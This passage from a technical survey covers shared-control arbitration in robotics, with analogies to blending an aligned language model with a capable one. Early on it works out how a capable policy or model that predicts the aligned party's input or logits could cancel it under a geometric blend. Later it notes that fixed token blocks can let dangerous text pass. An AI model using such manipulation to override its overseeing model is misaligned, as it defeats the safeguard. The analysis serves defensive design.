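2. The robot keeps some authority after every push. The sum can then be zero every time only if p = −(w/(1 − w))u, so the policy must always point directly against the user, at exactly the size that cancels the push.

The second case includes a robot that has all the authority and stays still. If the user has any authority, the robot can trap them only if its plan p or weight w depends on their latest push, because a given p and w cancel only one push.

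The theorem guarantees movement, but not that the user can reach a chosen place. Aronson and Short proved that assistance based on predicting the user's goal limits which motions the user can cause, and pulls the robot towards a preset list of goals whatever the user's input. A user whose goal is not on that list can therefore keep moving without reaching it.

For an assistive robot the exception is a technicality, but it would matter for a capable policy with other aims. Dragan and Srinivasa describe the exception as one in which the arbitration is "computed adversarially", yet a hostile policy would not need to control the arbitration. If w is fixed and the policy knows both w and the user's command, it can produce any motion v by proposing

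p = (v − wu) / (1 − w)

If the weight w on the user's command is 0.8 and the user pushes 10 cm forward, a policy that proposes 90 cm backward makes the robot move 10 cm backward, because 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 90 = −10. A high w protects the user only if something limits the size of the robot's proposals. If no proposal can be larger than the user's command, the robot cannot cancel that command when w is above 0.5.

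The same algebra applies to language models. A geometric blend averages logits, which are unbounded, so a capable model that could predict the small model's logits could set its own to give the blend any distribution. A linear blend prevents this because each token's probability is at least the aligned model's probability for it times that model's weight in the blend. A base model does not manipulate a geometric blend in this way. To do so, a model would have to predict the small model's logits closely at every token and use those predictions to counteract them.

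### Shared control as the most probable joint plan

Trautman (2015), in *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments*, starts from probabilities rather than commands. The method considers pairs of paths, one that the person might intend and one that the robot might take, and looks for the most probable pair given everything observed so far. The robot then takes the first step of its own path in that pair. Leaving out the paths of other people nearby, which the full version also includes, the probability of a pair is proportional to

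ψ(h, r) · p(h) · p(r)

Here h is the person's path and r is the robot's. The program estimates p(h) from the person's commands, and p(r) is high for paths that are safe and efficient. The remaining factor, ψ, measures how closely the two paths agree. Trautman uses exp(−(h − r)²/2γ), which is 1 when the paths coincide and falls towards zero as they separate. The constant γ sets how much disagreement the system tolerates.

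Linear blending turns out to be a special case. Suppose the person intends exactly the current command and nothing else, and the robot's distribution is a single bell curve around one best path, with variance σ². Multiplying this curve by ψ, which is also a bell curve, gives a third bell curve with its peak at

w · (person's command) + (1 − w) · (robot's best path), where w = σ² / (σ² + γ)

If σ² is three times γ, for example, w is 0.75. Under this formula, the person should have more authority when the robot is less sure of its path, or when the system tolerates less disagreement.

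This derivation requires each party to have a single preferred plan. Trautman's main theorem is that once either party has several good plans, the linear blend is in general no longer the most probable joint plan. Linear blending discards all but each party's favourite before comparing the two parties' plans, so it can miss the best pair, which may include one party's second choice.

Trautman also objects to a common refinement in which the robot predicts the user's goal from their movements, plans a path to it and then blends that path with the same movements, because this uses the same evidence twice. A controller does not need to be a consistent statistical estimate, and designers who tune w by trial may partly correct for the repetition. But the double counting undermines interpreting w as a probability.

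### One party goes left and the other right

Suppose an obstacle two metres wide stands straight ahead of a small robot. The person steers to pass 1.5 m to the right of its centre, and the robot's best path passes 1.5 m to the left. Both paths are safe, but at w = 0.5 their average runs into the middle of the obstacle. The blend passes 3w − 1.5 metres to the right of centre, so it hits the obstacle at any w between about 0.17 and 0.83. At lower w the robot overrides the person's safe choice, and at higher w it gives the person little help.

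Many systems stop the robot when they predict a collision. Trautman (2017), in *Breaking the Human-Robot Deadlock*, calls the resulting freeze an unnecessary deadlock, since either the person or the robot alone would have passed the obstacle. Dragan and Srinivasa's theorem still holds here. The person can get out of the deadlock by steering much further right than they want to go, or by giving in and going left.

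Now suppose the robot's planner keeps a second path, which passes 1.2 m to the right. This path is a tighter fit, so the planner gives it a probability of 0.4 and the left-hand path 0.6. To find the best joint plan, the program multiplies each probability by exp(−d²/(2(γ + σ²))), where d is the distance between that path and the person's. If γ + σ² is 0.5 square metres, this factor is about 0.0001 for the left-hand path, 3 m away, and 0.91 for the right-hand path, 0.3 m away. The product for the right-hand path is therefore about 5,000 times larger. The robot still follows a compromise between its own path and the person's, but both are now on the same side of the obstacle.

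Trautman argues that this removes the need for hand-tuned weights because the rules of probability determine the choice, but somebody still has to choose γ. If γ + σ² were more than about 11 square metres in this example, the planner's preference for the left would outweigh the disagreement, and the robot would override the person.

### The startled driver and the overcautious merge

Trautman (2016), in *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control*, uses two driving examples to argue that no guard that ignores the person's unsafe commands can fix linear blending in every situation.

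In one example, a driver who has been reading looks up, wrongly decides that the car is about to crash, and jerks the wheel. A car that switches control gives the driver full control at that moment. A linear blend averages the driver's steering with the car's safe path, which can also send the car into danger. With a guard, the car ignores the driver and continues safely.

In the other, the car has to merge into heavy traffic. The planner gives every safe merge a low probability, so its best plan is to wait. The driver spots a gap, perhaps after making eye contact with another driver, and steers towards it. The guard treats this command as unsafe, so the car doesn't move. Trautman argues that without the guard, the car could merge only by risking a crash.

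Choosing the most probable joint plan handles both examples without a guard. The planner has no plausible path into oncoming traffic, so the startled driver's steering can't select one. In the merge example, the planner has a few improbable paths into the gap, and the driver's steering can make one of them more probable than waiting. But this works only if the planner rates the two dangers correctly. If it gave the merge no probability, the car would freeze under this method too. If it gave the oncoming lane a little probability, a hard enough jerk of the wheel could select that lane.

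The geometric blend has the same weakness, and the two methods are closely related. As γ shrinks towards zero, the person's path and the robot's must coincide, so the best joint plan is the single path with the highest product of the two probabilities. This is also the most probable path under a geometric blend with w = 0.5, if the blend is applied to whole paths instead of single steps.

### Arbitrating between distributions of plans

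In 2017, Trautman extended the argument to a wider class of methods, including switching and virtual fixtures. Trautman argues that they all fail when a person's goal is unclear or the robot has several workable solutions, because they arbitrate between single samples, such as one command from each party, instead of between whole distributions of plans.

The difference shows up when the person's commands are ambiguous too. Suppose the commands suggest the right-hand side with probability 0.7 and the left with 0.3, while the robot's planner still gives the left 0.6 and the right 0.4. The agreement factor is 1 for paths on the same side and 0.0001 for paths on opposite sides.

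| Joint plan | Product of the two probabilities | After the agreement factor |
|---|---|---|
| Person right, robot left | 0.42 | 0.00004 |
| Both right | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Both left | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Person left, robot right | 0.12 | 0.00001 |

Linear blending takes each party's favourite plan, so it averages the pair in the top row. When agreement between the two plans also counts, that pair gets almost no weight, and passing on the right becomes the best joint plan, even though it is the robot's second choice.

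The agreement factor also keeps the calculation small. If a person has two plausible plans and a robot has five, there are ten possible pairs, and longer lists quickly produce more. If the plans lie far apart, each of the person's plans is close to at most one of the robot's, and the agreement factor removes the other pairs. Trautman's method keeps only as many pairs as there are plans in the shorter list, so two of the ten would remain.

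*Sparse Interacting Gaussian Processes* (Trautman, 2017) applies the same idea to robots moving through crowds, without an operator. Its factor gives more weight to paths on which people and robots keep out of each other's way. A planner that samples individual paths needs a number of samples that grows as 2^(2 × people × time steps). With three people and ten time steps, that is 2⁶⁰, or about a billion billion. Describing each person by a few families of paths, such as passing on the left or the right, reduces this to 2³, or eight.

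Other roboticists have tried simpler remedies. In *Learning to Arbitrate Human and Robot Control using Disagreement between Sub-Policies*, Oh, Toussaint and Mainprice (2021) trained an arbitration rule to recognise forks, where the robot's own options diverge, and to give the person more authority there. In the obstacle example, this would raise w before the two sides separate and lower it once the person had chosen. In *Natural Gradient Shared Control*, Oh, Wu and colleagues (2020) observed that a blended action may be worse than following either policy, and replaced the average with an optimisation that pursues what the user seems to want while limiting the KL divergence from the robot's policy.

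### How far the theorem reaches, and what tests found

In these proofs, "suboptimal" means only that the linear blend is not the peak of Trautman's joint distribution, so anyone who rejects that distribution as a description of good shared control can reject the conclusion too. The exact recovery of linear blending also depends on the bell-shaped measure of agreement. Trautman states that the suboptimality holds for any measure, but a measure that ignored disagreement would make the robot's own best path optimal, and that path is a linear blend with w = 0. Trautman grants that linear blending is optimal when the two favourites lie close together. The proof therefore establishes that the best joint plan need not be a linear blend, but not how often or how badly the blend fails in practice.

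The 2015 paper contains no experiments, and its driving examples are thought experiments. Some indirect support comes from autonomous robots that cross crowds. Trautman reports that, at densities from 0.1 to 0.7 people per square metre, planners that predicted people's movements independently of the robot's were about three times less safe than planners that modelled them jointly.

A direct comparison gave a much less clear result. Ezeh, Trautman and colleagues, in *Comparing shared control approaches for alternative interfaces*, had able-bodied volunteers drive a simulated wheelchair along a tight corridor, across an open space and through a narrow doorway. Besides a joystick, they used a head-array, a set of three switches worked with the head, and a sip-and-puff switch, which a user works by sucking and blowing. The linear blend gave the planner more authority near obstacles. Ten people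 completed every condition, with these average numbers of collisions:

| Interface | No assistance | Linear blend | Most probable joint plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sip-and-puff switch | 29.0 | 9.4 | 5.4 |
| Head-array | 8.6 | 1.3 | 2.2 |

Both methods reduced collisions significantly, and Ezeh and colleagues concluded that they performed similarly overall. The joint plan did better on average with the harder interface, but the linear blend's results varied widely there, with a standard deviation of 14.1 collisions. With the head-array, participants preferred the linear blend and found it quicker to learn. *Probabilistic vs linear blending approaches to shared control for wheelchair driving* (2017) tested the group's first version of the controller and reported that it was safer than linear blending, particularly for novices.

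Neither outcome settles the theoretical question, partly because the simulator study simplified the theory. It modelled the person as having one preferred command, with some uncertainty around it for the two switch interfaces, so the simulated person never had two distinct plans. Ezeh and colleagues also set γ by trial and error. In their version, the chair always executes one of the planner's commands, which should make it as safe as the planner. The remaining collisions happened because the map was too coarse for the tightest gaps.

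Song, Du and colleagues (2025) return to Trautman's obstacle problem in *Robot Trajectron V2*, calling it the "disagreement dilemma", and complain that probabilistic methods often reduce to linear blending in practice. Their controller learns several possible paths from demonstrations and updates their probabilities as the user steers. In a test where 26 novices drove a virtual robot by keyboard, the controller had no collisions, while direct control had collisions in 5.4% of trials. But users failed to finish 2.7% of trials because the controller sometimes overrode their commands. The test did not include linear blending, so the results show that a controller with several plans can work well, but not that it works better than blending.

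### Switching plans within a text

A blend of two language models can switch between two coherent plans partway through an answer. This differs from the robot's collision with an obstacle, because a mixture of token distributions always produces a whole token. Suppose a user asks how long it takes to drive 120 miles at 60 miles per hour. One model's likely solution stays in miles and divides 120 by 60. The other model's converts both numbers to kilometres and divides 193 by 97. Both reach two hours. A blend that converts the distance but then returns to the first plan divides 193 by 60 and gets 3.2 hours, even though at least one model favoured each token. Switching plans can also affect safety, as when an answer opens with a refusal and then supplies the dangerous instructions.

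Trautman's theorem applies here only by analogy. Linear blending in robotics keeps only one command from each party, whereas a next-token distribution includes the opening tokens of every plan the model might follow, weighted by their probabilities. What is lost is information about later tokens, because two plans can begin with the same word and a rule based only on the next token cannot distinguish them.

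How often a blend switches plans depends mainly on how likely each model is to continue a plan that the other started. Suppose the answer is following the aligned model's plan and has ten more points at which it could switch. At each point, the aligned model continues the plan with a probability of 0.99, and the capable model with a probability of only 0.8, because it gives more weight to its own plan. Sampling from a linear blend at w = 0.5 continues the plan with a probability of 0.895 at each point, so it passes all ten without switching only 33% of the time. For a geometric blend, if continuing and switching are the only two options, the figure is 61%. For either model writing alone, it would be 90% if the model continued its own plan with a probability of 0.99 at each point. Greedy decoding would never switch in this example, because continuing is always more likely than switching.

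There are probably fewer switches than this, because both models read the text so far and a base model is trained to continue it. If the capable model also continued the aligned model's plan with a probability of 0.99, the blend would be as consistent as either model alone. In contrast, a robot's planner that ignores the person's earlier choices will keep proposing the left-hand path until the robot has passed the obstacle.

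Switching plans sometimes improves an answer. The words "So, let's" led Llama-2-70b to work through the basketball problem instead of guessing, and the whole benefit came from that change of plan. As in the merge example, the large model could carry out the better plan but was unlikely to start it. The earlier calculation, in which a linear blend completed a two-token answer more often than either model did alone, assumed that the right token at each position did not depend on the tokens before it. Mixing is much riskier when a later token is right under one plan and wrong under the other, as 60 and 97 are in the driving problem.

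For language models, the equivalent of Trautman's remedy would be to arbitrate between longer stretches of text. Choosing one model at random to write the whole answer avoids mixing plans but gives up the benefit of combining the models' abilities. A program could instead have both models draft several complete answers and pick the one with the highest product of probabilities, but on long answers this would run into the same lack of overlap as consensus sampling. A compromise that needs less computation is to let one model keep control until the end of a sentence or a step in a calculation.

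An experiment could separate the effect of switching between models from the effect of using a weaker model by comparing a linear blend at w = 0.5 with a coin flip that assigns each whole answer to one model. Both give each model half the control on average, but only in the blend can a switch between models change the plan partway through an answer. If the blend's answers contradicted themselves more often, plan switching would be the likely cause.

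## Oscillation when authority shifts back and forth

Many controllers change w with the situation, for instance by giving the robot more authority near an obstacle. This creates a feedback loop, because w affects how the machine moves and its new position then affects w. When the person and the robot disagree, the loop can make the machine shake or stop. A similar loop can lock in a wrong guess when the robot is guessing the person's goal.

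### A machine caught at a boundary

Suppose a person always pushes a machine forward along a line at 1 cm per second, and a robot always pushes it back at the same speed. The person has full control behind a boundary, and the robot has full control beyond it. The person pushes the machine across the boundary, the robot takes over and pushes it back, and the person takes over again, a pattern engineers call chattering. If the program updates w ten times a second, control can change hands ten times a second while the machine stays within about a millimetre of the boundary.

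Chattering happens here because each party pushes the machine into the region where the other has control. If the regions were swapped, the party in control would push the machine away from the boundary and keep control.

Now let w fall smoothly from 1 at one centimetre behind the boundary to 0 at one centimetre beyond it. If x is the position in centimetres, then w = (1 − x)/2 and

velocity = w · (+1) + (1 − w) · (−1) = 2w − 1 = −x

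With smoothing, the machine slows as it approaches the boundary and stops at x = 0, where w = 0.5, instead of oscillating. The person can get it moving again by pushing harder, as Dragan and Srinivasa's theorem guarantees, but doubling the push moves it only a third of a centimetre before it stops again.

Izadi and Ghasemi (2020), in *Modulation of Control Authority in Adaptive Haptic Shared Control Paradigms*, found a similar standstill in a simulated car. The driver and an automatic system tried to steer around an obstacle in opposite directions. When both held the wheel with the same stiffness, their torques cancelled and the wheel stayed almost straight. The wheel turned once the automatic system could adjust its stiffness, loosening when the driver's grip was firm and stiffening when the grip was too weak to steer safely. The simulated driver did not grip harder when the wheel resisted,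 but a real driver might, which would create another feedback loop.

### Chattering in a peg-in-hole task

Owan, Garbini and Devasia (2015), in *Uncertainty-based Arbitration of Human-Machine Shared Control*, recorded chattering on a real robot arm. The task was to put a peg into a hole whose location the robot knew only approximately. The robot followed a fixed path to the expected location. A person moved a hand controller with force feedback and could see the real hole through a camera once the arm was close. The program averaged the two commanded positions, with

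w = ½ [1 − erf(d / (σ√2))]

Here d is the peg's distance from the expected surface, σ is the standard deviation of the error in that surface's location, and erf is a standard function for computing bell-curve probabilities. The formula gives the probability that the peg has already reached the real surface. With σ at 10 mm, w is about 0.02 at a distance of 20 mm, 0.16 at 10 mm and 0.5 at the expected surface. The person therefore gains authority near the goal, where the robot's plan is most likely to fail, whereas in Dragan and Srinivasa's version the robot does.

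Although this weight is smooth, it chattered when the two commands were far apart and d was close to σ. A possible explanation comes from a simplified model in which the program calculates w from the arm's last position and the arm then moves exactly to the blended command. At 10 mm from the surface, w changes by about 0.024 per millimetre. If the person's command is 50 mm higher than the robot's, a 1 mm position error changes the next command by about 1.2 mm in the opposite direction, so each correction is larger than the last. If the commands differ by less than about 41 mm, the corrections shrink. The real arm could not follow commands exactly, so its limit would differ. Even so, a smooth weight can still chatter if it changes too steeply for the size of the disagreement.

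Owan and colleagues added a low-pass filter to stop the chattering by making w approach each new value gradually. They set its time constant to 0.08 seconds, slightly shorter than the 0.1 seconds they cite for human reflexes. In the one recording they published, the chattering disappeared when they turned the filter on. That recording doesn't show how common chattering was or whether the filter affected success at the task.

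Shared control tolerated much larger position errors than the robot alone. Over 70 runs each, with the hole up to 30 mm from its expected place, the robot alone failed more often than it succeeded once the error exceeded 6 mm. Shared control succeeded every time, though it took 5.79 seconds on average instead of 4.52. One experienced user did all the shared runs and none without the robot's help, so the experiment cannot show whether shared control outperformed the better of the two working alone.

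### The delay that each remedy adds

A filter delays every change of authority. After a sudden change in the target value, w covers 63% of the distance in one time constant and 95% in three, which is 0.24 seconds in the peg experiment. A slow filter can also cause new oscillation. In the example with the smooth weight, a time constant above 0.25 seconds would make the machine overshoot the boundary and swing back before settling.

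Hysteresis uses different thresholds for taking control and returning it. Suppose the robot takes control 1 cm beyond the boundary and returns it 1 cm behind the boundary. Control then switches every two seconds instead of ten times a second. The oscillation continues because the two parties still disagree, but it is slower and wider. Hysteresis works better against noise, since small fluctuations in a measurement no longer cause a switch. It adds a delay equal to the time the system takes to cross the gap between the thresholds.

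*Barrier Pairs for Safety Control of Uncertain Output Feedback Systems* (2022) uses two thresholds on a measure of danger. A safety controller takes over when the measure reaches the upper threshold and returns control to the original controller when it falls below the lower one. The proof shows that this fall happens in finite time, so the original controller always gets control back. Raising both thresholds reduces the number of interventions but leaves less margin for safety.

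Rapid switching can destabilise a system even when each controller would be stable alone. A controller may briefly increase an error before reducing it, and switching too early can prevent the reduction every time. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (2026) proves that hysteresis, which uses a different threshold for switching in each direction, can guarantee a minimum time between switches. The score that triggers a switch can change only so fast, so it takes time to cross the gap between the thresholds. If that time is long enough, the system is also stable.

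A minimum holding time achieves the same separation directly by keeping each party in control for a fixed period. The textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) warns that too short a period can lead to instability, while too long a period makes the system slow to respond. *Robust output stabilization* (2009) adds that the system can drift well past a threshold during the hold, whereas hysteresis reacts as soon as the system reaches one. In the one-dimensional example, a one-second hold lets the machine travel a centimetre past the boundary.

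The delay can apply in only one direction. *An Extended Convergence Result for Behaviour Tree Controllers* (2023) considers a learned controller and a second controller that reduces risk. The second takes over immediately, but the learned controller regains control only after the risk has been acceptable for a set number of seconds. This rule delays a switch only when waiting is safe, and the paper proves that the system still reaches its goal.

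These remedies are harder to apply when the person and the robot can each take control independently. In *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots* (2019), operators and the robot's AI sometimes switched control back and forth, and switches were significantly more frequent than when only the operator could make them. Tasks took longer when the AI switched more often. The conflict may have slowed people down, or the AI may have intervened more for those already struggling.

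Wu, Zhao and Yu (2025), in *Shared Control for Vehicle Lane-Changing with Uncertain Driver Behaviors*, call frequent transfers of authority the main drawback of switching, and avoid them by adding the car's acceleration command to the driver's. They prove that a speed disturbance from the car ahead does not grow, on average, by the time it reaches the car behind, even if the driver changes randomly between two driving modes and the controller sometimes misidentifies the mode. However, the proof assumes these changes happen at fixed rates. The controller also estimates the driver's mode from speed and distance, which its assistance affects, and the proof does not cover this feedback loop.

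### Deriving the thresholds from costs

Engineers often choose switching thresholds by trial. A line of work called FlipDyn derives them from the cost of switching and the cost of leaving the wrong party in charge. FlipDyn originally modeled opponents competing for control of a system. *Flip Co-op* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2025) adapts it to a person and an autonomous controller with the same aim, one of which has full control at each step. Each attempt to change who is in control has a cost, *h* for the person and *a* for the controller. If the person tries to take over without the controller's agreement, the attempt succeeds with probability *p*.

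Let D be the expected future cost of leaving the autonomous controller in charge, minus the expected future cost with the person in charge. The rule has two parts:

1. If the person is in control, they hand over when D falls to −(h + a) or below.
2. If the controller is in control, the person tries to take over when D is between h/p and a/(1 − p). Above that range, the two agree on a handover.

With h = 0.3, a = 0.2 and p = 0.7, the person tries to take control once D reaches 0.43, and gives it up only when D falls to −0.5. Between those values, whoever has control keeps it. The rule therefore produces hysteresis without hand-picked thresholds.

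The 2025 paper proves that these choices form an equilibrium, in which neither party could reduce the shared cost by changing only its own choice. It gives explicit formulas for linear systems with quadratic costs. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) adds that taking over without agreement can be worthwhile only if p is at least h/(h + a), which is 0.6 in this example.

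The 2026 paper also presents the rule as the best joint choice, but this is not always true below that value of p. If p is 0.3 and D is 0.4, the rule calls for an agreed handover, which saves 0.4 but costs 0.5. Doing nothing is also an equilibrium and would have a lower cost. One simulation in the 2025 paper uses a p below the corresponding value, which may be why its computed costs jump between different levels early in the run.

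Both papers tested the method only in simulation. The 2025 paper used a system with one variable and a car following a path with a bend, and the 2026 paper used a drone that moved only up and down. Over 1,000 simulated drone flights, the average costs were:

| Strategy | Total cost | Average number of switches |
|---|---|---|
| FlipDyn rule | 40.5 | 1.8 |
| Person always in control | 43.2 | 0 |
| Autonomous controller always in control | 45.6 | 0 |
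| Switch at a single error threshold | 55.3 | 0.92 |

The FlipDyn rule beat the better party by 6%, and the single threshold did worse than either party alone. Banik and Hovakimyan attribute the single threshold's poor result to unnecessary switches, but it switched less often than their own rule. Bad timing is a more likely explanation, because the switching cost grows with the square of the error. Waiting for a large error therefore raises the cost of each attempt, whether or not it succeeds. The simulation gave the FlipDyn rule the exact value of p at every step, which nobody would know for a real person.

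### A robot that confirms its own guess

A robot that predicts the person's goal can create a different feedback loop. It guesses a goal, helps the arm move towards it, and then treats that movement as evidence for its guess. Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, trace the problem to a common shortcut, which Dragan and Srinivasa also used: estimating the goal from where the arm started and where it is now. This works if the person made the whole movement, but not if the robot made part of it.

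Suppose a robot estimates a probability of 0.55 that a person wants the cup on the left and 0.45 that they want the cup on the right. The person pushes straight ahead, which is equally likely for either cup, and the robot adds some movement to the left. If the robot assumes each step to the left is twice as likely when the person wants the left cup, three steps raise that cup's probability to 0.91, although the person has shown no preference for it. A system that gives the robot more authority as its confidence grows would then push left even harder.

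The remedy is to infer the goal only from the person's inputs:

p(inputs | goal) = Π p(inputₜ | positionₜ, goal)

At each moment, the program calculates how likely the person's command would be for a given goal and the arm's current position. It multiplies these probabilities over time and uses Bayes' rule to update its estimate of the goal. The robot's own movement changes the arm's position but does not count as evidence. In the example, the left cup's probability stays at 0.55 until the person does something that favours one cup. Javdani and colleagues show a case in which a robot arm moved without user input and the goal probabilities did not change.

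This remedy assumes that people steer as they would without assistance. A person who stops pushing because the robot is already moving, or who pushes too far to the right to resist it, gives inputs that partly reflect the robot's behaviour. The paper's user study compared two ways of assisting people, so it did not measure how much the change in prediction helped.

### The same loops in text

Every token that either model writes becomes input to both. Under Fei and colleagues' gate, the text so far determines the capable model's confidence, which determines which model writes the next word, and that word changes the text. If the threshold is 0.4 and the capable model's top probability is 0.38, 0.42, 0.39 and 0.41 at four successive points, control changes hands at every point. With separate thresholds of 0.3 and 0.5 for switching in each direction, it would not change at all. Text cannot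 return to an earlier position as the machine on the line does, so chattering here means rapid alternation between models, and sometimes between plans. A standstill has no direct counterpart, because a blend always produces another token.

*MixReasoning* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) combines filtering, hysteresis and a holding time in one model that can reason in detail or concisely. The program averages the model's confidence over a window of recent tokens. It switches to detailed reasoning when this average falls below one threshold and back to concise reasoning when it rises above a higher one, but only after the model has written at least a full window in its current mode. On four benchmarks, the average length of Qwen3-8B's answers fell from 7,027 tokens to 5,120, while accuracy rose from 77.4% to 78.3%. This comparison tests the whole method, so it does not show how much each remedy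 contributed.

When the program switches to detailed reasoning, it also deletes and rewrites the last window of text. This can undo the harm done by a late switch, as long as nobody has read the deleted text.

In *Don't Throw Away Your Pretrained Model* (Feng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), pretrained, fine-tuned and aligned versions of the same eight-billion-parameter model take turns writing blocks of 50 tokens, and another trained model chooses which goes next. The fixed block acts as a holding time, chosen partly to avoid interrupting a model's reasoning at every token. The method beat all the alternatives tested on 13 of 18 tasks. As a safety measure, though, a fixed block has the same weakness as a holding time in robotics, because the aligned model cannot step in until the block ends, and 50 tokens can be enough for a dangerous instruction. It would be safer to let the aligned model take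 over immediately and return control only after a run of acceptable tokens.

A capable model can also reinforce its own mistake, like a robot that confirms its own guess. If it starts a solution with the wrong formula, it may be very confident in the steps that follow. A gate based on that confidence then stays closed, and the error carries through the answer. The aligned model has the same formula in its context and may continue from it too.

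A program cannot simply ignore the capable model's tokens, since both models need the whole text to predict the next word. The closest equivalent of the robotics remedy would be to record which token the aligned model ranks first at every position, including those where the capable model writes. The program could then use those top-ranked tokens, instead of the written ones, to estimate which plan the aligned model favours. As with the robot, the capable model's choices would still affect the aligned model's input, but the program would no longer treat them as evidence of the aligned model's plan.

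## User studies of how much control to give the robot

How much control a robot should have depends largely on how often it misjudges the person's goal and how serious each mistake is. Roboticists have measured both in experiments with people. Some participants also chose to keep more control, even though giving more of it to the robot would have made them faster.

### Timid and aggressive assistance

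In their 2012 study, Dragan and Srinivasa asked eight students to make a robot arm grasp the farther of two objects on a table. A tracking system followed each participant's body, and the robot treated the pose of the participant's arm as the command.

The target was within comfortable reach on easy tasks and at the limit of the interface's reach on hard ones. Half the time, the experimenters told the robot which object the participant wanted. The other half of the time, the robot predicted that the participant wanted whichever object was closest to their input, so it was wrong until the participant had clearly moved towards the right one.

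The robot's confidence rose as the participant approached the object the robot had predicted. In the timid mode, the weight w given to the person fell as confidence rose, but never to 0. In the aggressive mode, w dropped to 0 once confidence passed a threshold. After practising without assistance, each participant did all four types of task in both modes, for 64 trials in total.

A trial took about 28 seconds on average. Wrong predictions added 30.1 seconds, hard tasks added 22.9 seconds, and aggressive assistance added 19.4 seconds overall. All three effects were statistically significant, but the effect of aggressive assistance depended on the prediction:

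| | Right prediction | Wrong prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Easy task | About the same time in both modes | Timid mode faster |
| Hard task | Aggressive mode faster for every participant | Timid mode faster |

Dragan and Srinivasa expected task difficulty, the robot's correctness and its aggressiveness to interact. They predicted that aggressive assistance would work best on hard tasks when the robot was right, and that timid assistance would work best on easy tasks when it was wrong. This three-way interaction was not significant (p = .11, against a threshold of .05), though they believe a larger sample would strengthen the effect. The study is therefore good evidence that a robot with the wrong goal should not take over, but weaker evidence about how much task difficulty matters.

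Participants also rated which mode they preferred for each type of task, and their preferences mostly followed the times, with a correlation of .66. But on easy tasks where the robot predicted correctly, some participants preferred the slightly slower timid mode because they felt more in control. Others followed the robot's motion in the aggressive mode without realising they had lost control, and thought the robot was matching their movements very well.

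### The break-even error rate

The overall result seems to favour timid assistance, but that result depends on how often the robot was wrong, which the experimenters set at half of all trials. Dragan and Srinivasa concluded from their data that aggressive assistance is more efficient if the robot is wrong less than 16% of the time.

A simple rule connects this threshold to the costs. Suppose that, compared with timid assistance, ceding control saves b seconds when the robot is right and costs c seconds when it is wrong. If the robot is wrong with probability e, the average saving is

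(1 − e)b − ec

This is positive when

e < b / (b + c)

A threshold of 16% means c is 0.84/0.16 times b, so a wrong takeover loses about five times as much time as a right one saves. With the robot wrong half the time, aggressive assistance should lose (c − b)/2 seconds on average. If that equals the reported overall effect of 19.4 seconds, b is roughly 9 seconds and c roughly 48.

The 16% threshold is an average over easy and hard tasks. On easy tasks, aggressive assistance saved almost no time when the robot was right, so there was little reason to risk an error. The whole benefit must have come from hard tasks, where it would be about 18 seconds. If the penalty was 48 seconds there too, the threshold for hard tasks was about 28%. These estimates come from averages over eight people, and b and c would be different for another robot or task.

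A robot that can predict when it is likely to be wrong can save time by taking over even if its overall error rate is above the threshold. Suppose it is wrong in 20% of tasks. With the estimates above, always taking over would lose about 2.4 seconds per task. But if its error rate is 5% in half of the tasks and 35% in the other half, taking over only in the first half saves about 3 seconds per task, averaged over all tasks.

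This works only if the robot's confidence reflects its real chance of being right. The confidence measure in the study was the distance to the predicted object, which can be small even when the prediction is wrong. A robot near the wrong cup would then take over when it should leave control to the user.

Faster recovery also raises the threshold, because it reduces the penalty c. Dragan and Srinivasa observed that when the robot headed for the wrong object, participants quickly moved against it, which lowered its confidence and returned control to them. Dragan and Srinivasa suggest detecting such opposition early. If earlier detection halved c to 24 seconds, the average threshold would rise from 16% to about 28%.

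Better prediction would help too. Dragan and Srinivasa tested a second prediction method on the recorded movements. It used the participant's starting position as well as their current one, and identified the right object for a significantly larger part of each movement. Both methods did worse on recordings from the aggressive mode, because people moved less precisely when the robot did most of the task. Giving a robot more control can therefore increase its error rate, so an error rate measured under timid assistance may underestimate the rate under aggressive assistance.

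The layout of the objects also matters. The target was always the farther object, which made the simple method look much worse than it would have with nearer targets. Dragan and Srinivasa found a weakness in the second method when they moved the other object in the recorded scenes. If both objects were in line with the starting point, a small deviation from that line made the method favour the farther one.

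### Why two earlier studies disagreed

Before this study, researchers had reached opposite conclusions about whether people like autonomous robots. You and Hauser (2011) gave people a complex motion-planning problem in a simulated environment. Participants preferred a fully autonomous mode, in which they only clicked on the goal, to modes that responded continuously to their input. Kim, Hazlett-Knudsen and colleagues (2012) studied people with spinal cord injuries who used a robot arm to grasp objects. Full autonomy took significantly less effort, but participants who controlled the arm manually were more satisfied on average after three weeks.

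Dragan and Srinivasa attribute the difference to task difficulty. Autonomy saved a lot of time on You and Hauser's hard problem, as aggressive assistance did in Dragan and Srinivasa's study when the task was hard and the prediction was right. On Kim and colleagues' easier tasks, manual and autonomous control took about the same time, so participants had less to gain by giving up control. Opinions were similarly split on Dragan and Srinivasa's easy tasks.

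The break-even rule suggests another reason. Participants in You and Hauser's study specified their goal by clicking on it, so the robot was unlikely to pursue the wrong one. When e is close to zero, ceding control is worthwhile even if the penalty for a mistake is high. Both explanations are plausible, but the two studies also differed in their participants, robots and interfaces. An experiment that varied only the difficulty of the task would be a better test.

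### Hindsight optimisation

The rule assumes that a robot must pick one goal before it can help, but some movements are useful for several goals. If two cups stand in front of the robot, one to the left and one to the right, moving forward brings the hand closer to both. In their 2015 paper, Javdani and colleagues proposed choosing the action with the lowest expected cost over all possible goals:

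Q(a) = Σ p(g) · Q_g(x, a, u)

Here p(g) is the probability that the user wants goal g, x is the robot's current position and u is the user's input. Q_g is the cost of taking action a now and then completing goal g in the best way. The program weights each goal's cost by the goal's probability, adds the results and looks for the action with the smallest total.

The method is called hindsight optimisation because it plans as if the goal will become known right after the next action. An exact solution would have to account for everything the robot might learn from the user's later inputs, which is generally too much to compute. With this simplification, the robot never moves just to find out what the user wants. Javdani and colleagues consider this acceptable because the user gives inputs continually anyway.

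In their implementation, the cost increased with the time needed to reach the goal and with the squared difference between the robot's action and the user's command. The best action is then roughly the user's command plus an average of the pushes towards each goal, weighted by each goal's probability.

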